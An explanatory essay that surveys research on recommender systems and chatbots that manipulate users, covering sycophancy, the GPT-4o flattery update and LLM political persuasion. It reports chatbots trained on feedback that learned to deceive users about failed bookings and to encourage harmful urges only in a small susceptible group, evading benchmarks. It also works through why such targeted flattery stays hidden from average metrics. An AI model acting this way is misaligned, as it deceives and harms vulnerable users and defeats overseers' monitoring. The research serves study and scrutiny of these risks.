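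*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who gradually adopt whatever tastes they expect to be easier to satisfy. A recommender trained on long-run engagement achieved an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for one trained on the next response. But judged by the tastes users started with, the long-run recommender's choices were worth about nothing (−0.08), while the next-response recommender's were worth 1.99.

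### Do real recommenders behave like this?

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which a system trained to maximise long-run responses would manipulate users, and that nobody had measured how far this happens in practice. It could happen on a real platform only if the company rewarded the system for responses over a long period, recommendations noticeably changed people's tastes, and that effect could be detected in training among the other reasons people click.

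Some companies partly meet the first condition. YouTube and Meta have led work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues say has brought significant gains in real use. X's published formula, however, scores only the responses to the post in question. The last condition looks the hardest to meet. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender chose among three sources for five types of reader, and nothing else affected those readers' tastes. A real feed chooses among millions of posts for people whose jobs, friends and television also affect their tastes.

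If extreme viewers were easier to keep, one would expect a long-run recommender to make more of them. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, summarise recent audits of YouTube that found no "rabbit holes" leading to extremism and only very mild political narrowing. One experiment with automated accounts found that YouTube steered users with extreme tastes towards more moderate videos. Researchers still dispute whether it leans to one political side. This makes the strong form of the theory unlikely for politics on YouTube. It is less informative about slower changes in taste, or about subjects such as dieting and gambling, because the audits record what the platform offers and not what people come to want. (What feeds do to political opinions is a question for experiments on users.)

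A system can cater to tastes that people already have without being trained on their clicks. Ghasemian and colleagues gave three LLMs the real viewing histories of 97 Americans and told them to reorder YouTube's recommendations to suit each person. None of the models had been trained on those people's clicks, but two of them moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos before. The software that labelled the videos was imprecise, since human judges agreed with only 62% of its flags.

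### Training a chatbot on thumbs-ups

Training chatbots on ratings can similarly encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. People tend to favour replies that confirm what they think. They also rate replies straight away, before they have acted on the advice and found out whether it was any good, and they often cannot see what the chatbot did. It is unclear how much sycophancy comes from training on ratings, because models may also pick it up from their initial training text, which contains plenty of flattery.

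The risk depends partly on who rates the responses. A model normally has no personal information about a paid rater, so training on paid ratings can teach it only what pleases raters on average. But a user who presses the thumbs-up button may have just spent several messages describing their marriage or a drinking problem, and training on that feedback can teach the model what pleases people in similar situations.

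*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what such training would do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. They had it talk to users played by another LLM, which also estimated how those users would rate the replies. They then trained the chatbot to make replies like the best-rated ones more likely and those like the worst-rated ones less likely. They repeated the process with the updated chatbot and more users until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations in all.

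| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk with someone tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails, which the user cannot see | Not hearing about a failure | To say the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip |
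| Advice to someone unsure about, say, trying a first cigarette | Advice that led to a pleasant experience in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in most of these settings, although it was already rather sycophantic about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which is about three times the size of the Llama model.

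In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, since many people in distress would think better of a chatbot that told them a hard truth. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. The "gameable" users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their harmful urges. The others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the researchers did not tell it outright that these users were gullible.

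Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect this behaviour. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as it had before training, presumably because the benchmarks included nobody who resembled those users. Two countermeasures only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little in the therapy setting. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the chatbot from making false claims about bookings, but it then learned to discourage people from booking.

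The researchers also took a model trained with 10% gameable users and had it write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this is weak evidence that the model had anything like a plan.

### Why 2% is enough

In an invented example that explains the result, 98% of users rate honest answers 0.7 on average and validating answers, which tell them they are right, 0.5. The other 2% rate honest answers 0.4 and validating answers 0.9.

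| Policy | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.4 | 0.694 |
| Always validating | 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.508 |
| Validating only the 2% | 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.704 |

Flattering everyone would earn low ratings, so training would move away from it. The highest-rated policy is to flatter only the 2% and be honest with everyone else. Its average rating is only 0.01 higher than that of complete honesty, so a developer who watched the average would see a slight improvement and no reason to look further. But among the 2%, the rating has more than doubled, from 0.4 to 0.9, for answers that may be harming them.

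The policy requires the system to recognise the few susceptible users. Compared with answering honestly, flattering a susceptible user gains 0.5, while flattering an ordinary user by mistake loses 0.2. If q is the probability that a given user is susceptible, flattery yields an expected gain when 0.5q is greater than 0.2(1 − q), or when q is above about 29%. A system following this rule could be wrong about most of the people it flattered and still gain overall. But starting from 2%, a clue has to be about 20 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest to raise q to 29%. The backgrounds that Williams and colleagues wrote for their two groups were probably that informative. It is an open question whether real people's remarks are, though people reveal a good deal in what they type.

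### From simulated users to real ones

Nobody knows how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined how their simulated users gave feedback, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. They themselves call the set-up of the smoking advice unrealistic. Their conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and when they tried training over as many as ten steps, it became unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse. Their chatbots therefore exploited weaknesses that the simulated users already had, and the experiment is not evidence that a chatbot would learn to cultivate new ones over weeks.

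They did not repeat the experiment on people, for reasons of cost and ethics. They point instead to work with human raters by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that training on ratings can teach a model to convince people of wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much larger test at Meta. Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart, which users do about once in a thousand messages. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3). Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

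Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger. The models' tone became more positive and "bubbly". Helpfulness and safety, scored by separate reward models, fell somewhat, and helpfulness fell further when hearts counted for more. The conflict with safety arises partly because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one. Han and colleagues also found that pushing too hard for hearts led to replies that kept ending with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". People often give a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, and the model had learned to say goodbye without providing the pleasant conversation. This is a fairly innocent example of the proxy problem in a real product. The researchers did not report checking whether the chatbot treated a small group of users differently.

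Meta has continued to train for engagement, with some caution about the signals it uses. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase how widely and how deeply people engage, and seven of the eight publicly released versions did so in week-long experiments, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. But the main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which replies were more engaging. Meta used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or write back within ten minutes only to select replies as training examples. This was partly because user data remained noisy, and Nie and colleagues call how to use them in reinforcement learning an open question. The characters also got much better at following instructions. People talked to them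 more, but the engagement figures don't show whether this was because the characters were better company or because users had formed a stronger habit.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of this failure in a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what happened.

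OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also increased the sycophancy in some cases. The feedback was therefore probably one cause among several, but OpenAI's assessment was an early one, and the company published no experiment that removed the thumbs data to see whether the flattery went away.

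OpenAI's testing failed to catch the new model's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could have supported their concern. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. Sycophancy is hard to detect in a trial that measures success by whether users like the replies.

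In one respect the case differs from the 2% example. The flattery was widespread and often crude, and users spotted it within days. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had learned to pick out susceptible people, and a model that had done so would have been harder to catch. (What sycophancy does to users' mental health is a separate matter.)

In its first account of the sycophancy, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This makes sense for sycophancy, because people often discover only later that advice was bad. But it also means that training counts rewards over a longer period, in which a system can gain by changing what satisfies people. The remedy's success will depend on whether the company measures satisfaction by asking people how the advice turned out or by counting how often they come back.

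### Does good service pay better?

There is a reasonable case that companies have little to gain from exploiting their users' weaknesses, because users can leave. A feed that makes people miserable or a chatbot that gives them bad advice should eventually lose customers, and a scandal can speed up the loss. On this view, market pressure reflects users' considered judgements, which clicks leave out, and a company that plans ahead will correct the metrics it trains its systems on.

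Some of the evidence supports this. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point higher share of replies on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. A similar rise in thumbs-downs was associated with 7% lower odds. These ratings are therefore somewhat related to whether people find the product worth returning to, although cheerful people may simply give more hearts and keep more habits. OpenAI's reversal also shows a company acting quickly once the fault was plain, despite the results of its own trial.

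However, people also return to things that harm them, such as gambling, so coming back is an ambiguous sign. Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring users back. The ranking did make readers happier, but it did not make them less angry, anxious or sad. A week-long trial, like those of Meta's characters, also ends long before a reputation can suffer.

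Competition and reputation probably restrain faults that many users can see and dislike, as most of GPT-4o's were. They would be much less effective against a system that treated 98% of its users well and told the rest what they wanted to hear. Most users would have nothing to complain about, and the rest would be rating the system 0.9. Any complaint would have to come from a relative or a doctor, who would usually know of only one case.

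## How far can a conversation with a chatbot change political views and actions?

A chatbot can influence its users' politics even if it has learned no harmful behaviour from their ratings, because a party, a lobby group or the company that runs it can instruct it to argue for a policy. Researchers have tested this many times by telling a chatbot to persuade, paying people to talk to it, and measuring what changes.

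*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes the largest project of this kind, three experiments with British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. The paper counts 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people.

Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had two to ten exchanges with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

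Across all the models and instructions, the effect averaged 9.4 points on the scale after conversations of about nine minutes. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 15.2 points. These figures are average shifts in agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. A person can move a good deal, from 20 to 35 for example, and still disagree.

A 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. The GPT-4o message moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved people 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but its studies were much smaller and could have missed a difference of three points.

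### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions, to find out which of these mattered most.

| Change | Added effect (points on the 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
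| A reward model to choose replies, with open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model to choose replies, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, so how a company finishes a model can matter more than how large it is. (Tailoring the argument to the individual, which is a question of its own, added little.)

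Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would move the listener's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. They found that this raised a small Llama model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size and run it on a laptop, where no company can refuse the user's request.

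The instructions drew on eight approaches from research on persuasion, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's own moral values. The instruction to supply information persuaded people most. Moral appeals and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims in a conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

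### More claims, more of them false

The researchers checked 466,769 claims using a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of all the claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy usually fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model, which selected only for persuasion, also lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

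Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports senior author David Rand's explanation that a model forced to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

The false claims do not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims than under the ordinary instruction to supply facts, but it was no more persuasive. The false claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims overall.

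Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training and instructions. It was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

### Candidates in three elections

People may never have thought much about many of the 707 issues, and opinions on such issues are easy to change. Opinions of presidential candidates ought to be firmer. Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change them in a study that *Nature* published on the same day as the *Science* paper. They instructed chatbots to promote one candidate in the 2024 American presidential election or in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The researchers also told the chatbots to be respectful and factual, and the participants knew that the AI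 would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

In a study of 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him by 1.51 points according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), Cornell University's report of the study, or by 2.3 points according to Polskie Radio, which cites one of the researchers. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate moved only slightly in all three countries.

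The long and heavily covered American campaign may explain part of the gap, as 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* suggests. By the autumn of 2024, few Americans probably had much left to learn about Donald Trump. A smaller US experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs fits this explanation, with chatbots moving people by 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The Canadian effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from citing facts, Science in Poland reports.

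People who feel warmer towards a candidate may still not vote for them. Rand said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they intended to vote (News Central TV, *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who was not involved, told Science News that the chatbots changed how warmly people felt about the opposing candidate but not their view of their own. The chatbots also had instructions to make supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely, but they largely failed to do so, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find*.

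### Chatbots against adverts

Lin and colleagues estimated that the effects they found in America were about four times those of campaign adverts, but the advert figures came from experiments on other people in earlier elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two more directly. In the first of two experiments, some Americans watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others talked to one of four chatbots arguing the same thing. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3 points on average.

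The chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, far more than a speaker can say in a minute. The result therefore shows that a conversation has a larger effect than an advert, but not whether it has a larger effect per minute. A campaign can also show an advert to people who did not ask for it, which is much harder to do with a conversation.

The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on participants who disagreed with them. The share of participants won over was 18.7 percentage points higher with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with a placebo. The difference was 15.6 points for GPT-5, 14.7 for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8 for xAI's Grok 4. Claude also ranked first and Grok last in the earlier experiment, though the differences between models next to each other in the ranking were small.

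Chen and colleagues also tested the exact instruction to supply facts that had worked best in Britain, and it gave no advantage overall. It helped Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. This conflicts with the British results. The difference may be partly due to the models. The Americans also discussed only two issues, so the models may have run out of persuasive facts sooner. Facts probably help on average across many issues, but telling a model to supply them does not reliably make every model more persuasive.

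### Chatbots against people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with five groups of human persuaders. Each persuader exchanged text messages with a stranger about one of ten British policy questions. The strangers did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

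| Human persuaders | Their effect (points on the 0–100 scale) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

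The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After coaching, they wrote longer messages with 50% more claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual in any group reliably did better than the AI.

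The debaters' replies were 54 words long and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The AI's advantage over the best people therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write, and hardly at all from arguing better.

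The text format favoured the AI, which writes faster than people, and some of the rules increased its advantage. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The canvassers had learned to persuade in live conversation, where a voice or a face may help, so the experiment does not show that an AI would beat them face to face. But the AI's lead in text is real, because nobody deploying a chatbot would slow it down to be fair.

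### From opinions to signatures

The canvassers also competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had raised more than £800,000. After the conversation, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who had talked to Claude gave about 21p more than the control group.

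Few earlier studies had measured people's actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured them on a larger scale in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to get people to sign without revealing this aim. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

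In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In the second, which used newer models and different instructions, it raised the share by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave about 8p more of their bonus to the organisation, and in the second, the share who directed a 25p donation to it rose by 6.1 percentage points.

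Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots that changed the most opinions also collected the most signatures. The correlation between a chatbot's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, and with so few versions the experiments may have missed a moderate link. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.05 from 15 cases is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

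The evidence on information is stronger. Versions of the chatbot from which people said they learned more also changed opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the first and second experiments), but they did not collect more signatures. In the second experiment, the instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best of the eight at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

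Persuading opponents and getting supporters to act may be different tasks. Suppose that a petition calls for better protection of trees. A man who thinks this a waste of money hears some striking facts about flooding, and his support rises from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale, but he still won't sign. A woman whose support was already at 6 learns nothing that changes her view, but she signs because someone has asked her to act for the first time. The effect on him would appear in a survey of opinions but not in a count of signatures, while the effect on her would appear only in the count.

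Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. A campaign would therefore need to decide whether it wants to change opinions or gain signatures before choosing its chatbot's instructions.

In the candidate experiments, however, the chatbots did not make people more likely to vote. People can sign a petition on the spot in a minute or two, whereas they vote weeks later, when they may have forgotten the conversation. Getting people to sign a petition or give a few pence is weak evidence that a chatbot could get them to take bigger steps, such as changing their vote or giving £50 a month.

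### How long the effects last

In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect Lin and colleagues found in the United States remained after a month.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the listeners again about the policies they had discussed, mostly about ten months earlier. More than two-thirds of the original listeners replied (2,782 people). Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new choice about donating.

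Some of the effect of a 14-minute conversation remained after ten months, which is remarkable and makes it unlikely that people were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But a campaign would lose most of the effect unless the conversation took place shortly before the vote. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

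### Outside the survey

All these effects were measured in people whom researchers paid to have a political conversation. In the *Science* experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing money, and on average they continued for seven. But they had signed up to take a survey, and more things compete for people's attention on an ordinary evening.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared a paid conversation with something closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot for 3,160 American voters. One group used it normally for eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. For another group, the chatbot had instructions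 to slip in arguments whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much, and 40% of the group never had a conversation in which the policy came up. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew over time. The experiment confirms that a chatbot can persuade people who discuss a policy with it, but suggests that the difficult part is getting them to have that discussion.

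The chatbots in the main experiments were also instructed to persuade, and nobody argued against them. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction unless somebody adds it. In an election, voters hear from both sides, and if both use chatbots, some of the effects should cancel out. The experiments measure what one side could gain when the other does not respond, so multiplying the measured effects by the number of voters would not forecast an election result.

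### Is it wrong to be moved by facts?

A person who changes their mind after hearing 15 relevant and true facts has done what citizens are supposed to do. The facts would still be good reasons if the person knew exactly why the chatbot had chosen them, so by that test the chatbot has persuaded them without manipulating them. It would be odd to call this a harm because a machine supplied the facts, or because it could supply a lot of them.

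Researchers do not know why making more claims is more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, or that a longer list is more likely to include the point that matters to the listener. Both would be ordinary argument. But listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. This would be closer to manipulation, because the same model could produce an equally long list for the other side in seconds, and a listener who knew that would give the length less weight.

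False claims are a more obvious harm, and listeners are poor at detecting them. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation was barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The most persuasive conversations in the *Science* experiments each contained about seven false claims (30% of 22.5) and 16 true ones, compared with about one false claim (16% of 5.6) and five true ones in the average conversation. Whether the listener comes away better informed depends on how much harm the false claims do, which the experiments did not measure, and on what the conversation replaces. Human campaigners also leave things out and get things wrong, and in the contest some AI models were more accurate than the people while others were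 far less accurate.

Even an accurate chatbot misleads if it gives only one side. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the *Science* and *Nature* papers, Argyle points out that the better argument can win only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Lin and colleagues also found that, in all three countries they studied, chatbots promoting right-wing candidates made more false claims than those promoting left-wing ones, although all had instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that imbalances in the models' knowledge are the cause. If so, rival campaigns could give the same model the same instructions to stick to facts and still mislead their audiences to different degrees.

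The false claims do not seem necessary for persuasion. At 0.3 points per claim, deleting all seven from the most persuasive conversations would reduce their 16-point effect by about 2 points, and replacing them with true claims might not reduce it at all. But someone would have to check the claims first, and a campaign that measures only how many minds it changes has little reason to pay for that.

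## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

A campaign might prefer to buy personal data so that it can give each voter the argument most likely to persuade them. The British company Cambridge Analytica did much to make this idea famous. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts how, in 2016, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, was promoting the firm's supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their individual psychological weaknesses. The firm worked on Donald Trump's campaign that year and shut down in 2018, after several countries had opened investigations.

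### What Cambridge Analytica did

One of the most detailed accounts of the Cambridge Analytica case comes from Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2020), which examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, built a personality quiz app that about 300,000 Facebook users took. The app collected their data, and also their friends' data unless the friends had restricted this in their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that it collected data on up to 87 million people. Kogan used Facebook likes and quiz answers to model people's personalities, and his company sold Cambridge Analytica data that eventually covered about 30 million American voters.

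The ICO confirmed the data-gathering but doubted much of the sales talk. The company advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. The ICO found evidence of ten items of psychological data on each of 30 million people. Much of the other data was voter and consumer records from commercial suppliers. The analysts relied mainly on free, widely used software, and their predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. Some staff privately doubted their bosses' public claims.

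The company used its predictions to sort voters into groups for advertising, but the ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign used Kogan's data. It also found that the company had no part in Britain's EU referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. The ICO was investigating breaches of data law and did not measure whether any advert changed a vote. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can obtain data on millions of people who never agreed to it, but it provides almost no evidence about whether matching a message to a personality works.

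### Adverts matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on consumer products in three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Advertisers could not select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by their likes instead. For example, people who liked the television series *Stargate* tended to be introverted, and people who liked a page called "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

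In the largest campaign, for a beauty retailer, introverted and extraverted women saw adverts designed for one group or the other. Women who saw an advert that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw a mismatched one. The rates were about 15 and 10 purchases per 100,000 women, so matching brought one extra sale for roughly every 19,000 women reached. Matching had no effect on clicks. In the second campaign, for a crossword app, people who saw an advert that matched their openness to new experience were 1.31 times as likely to install it. Nearly all of that difference came from people low in openness.

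These comparisons are between the right advert and the wrong one, and an advert about a wild party may put shy women off. The gap has two parts:

matched − mismatched = (matched − generic) + (generic − mismatched).

Only the first part is a gain over an ordinary advert, and the third campaign came closer to measuring it. The campaign promoted a puzzle game to an audience that was introverted on average, using either the company's usual excitable slogan or a soothing one ("Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"). The soothing slogan raised installations from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. It may have been a better slogan for people in general, although the researchers say this does not fully explain the result.

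A more serious objection is that when an advertiser compares two versions of an advert, Facebook's delivery software may show them to different kinds of people, a problem that Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) call "divergent delivery". Suppose that, among the extraverts, the software showed the lively advert mostly to keen shoppers and the quiet one mostly to people who rarely buy anything. The lively advert would then sell more even if the wording made no difference. If the lively advert also reached the keener shoppers among the introverts, the bias would cancel out, because the lively advert is the mismatched one for introverts. But software that predicts each person's response could well show the lively advert to different kinds of people in the two groups.

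The published counts show that delivery was uneven. In the crossword campaign, 18,210 people low in openness saw the matching advert and 8,926 saw the other. An even random split would have produced similar numbers. Matz and colleagues found that their results held after they adjusted for age, and in the crossword campaign for gender too, but Facebook's software uses far more information than age and gender. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that pairing adverts with audiences affects sales, but weaker evidence that the personality match was the reason.

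### Messages written by language models

Writing a separate message for every voter used to be too expensive, but an LLM can do it for almost nothing. Studies disagree on whether tailoring makes the messages more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that it did, in four studies with 1,788 people. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political adverts were also more persuasive when matched to personality. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported that tailoring gave a large advantage in debates. However, Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, and they note that Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts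 had also found little gain in 2024. In the British experiments on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found a very small gain.

These studies tailored different things and made different comparisons.

| Study | What was tailored | Personal data used | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues (2024) | ChatGPT's messages about products, politics and health | Psychological profile, such as personality or ideology | Untailored messages | Tailored messages had more influence |
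| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4's side of a debate | Basic demographic facts | Human debaters without such facts | 81.2% higher odds of closer agreement |
| Argyle and colleagues | One GPT-4 message on immigration or schools | Answers from the start of the survey | One generic GPT-4 message | No clear gain |
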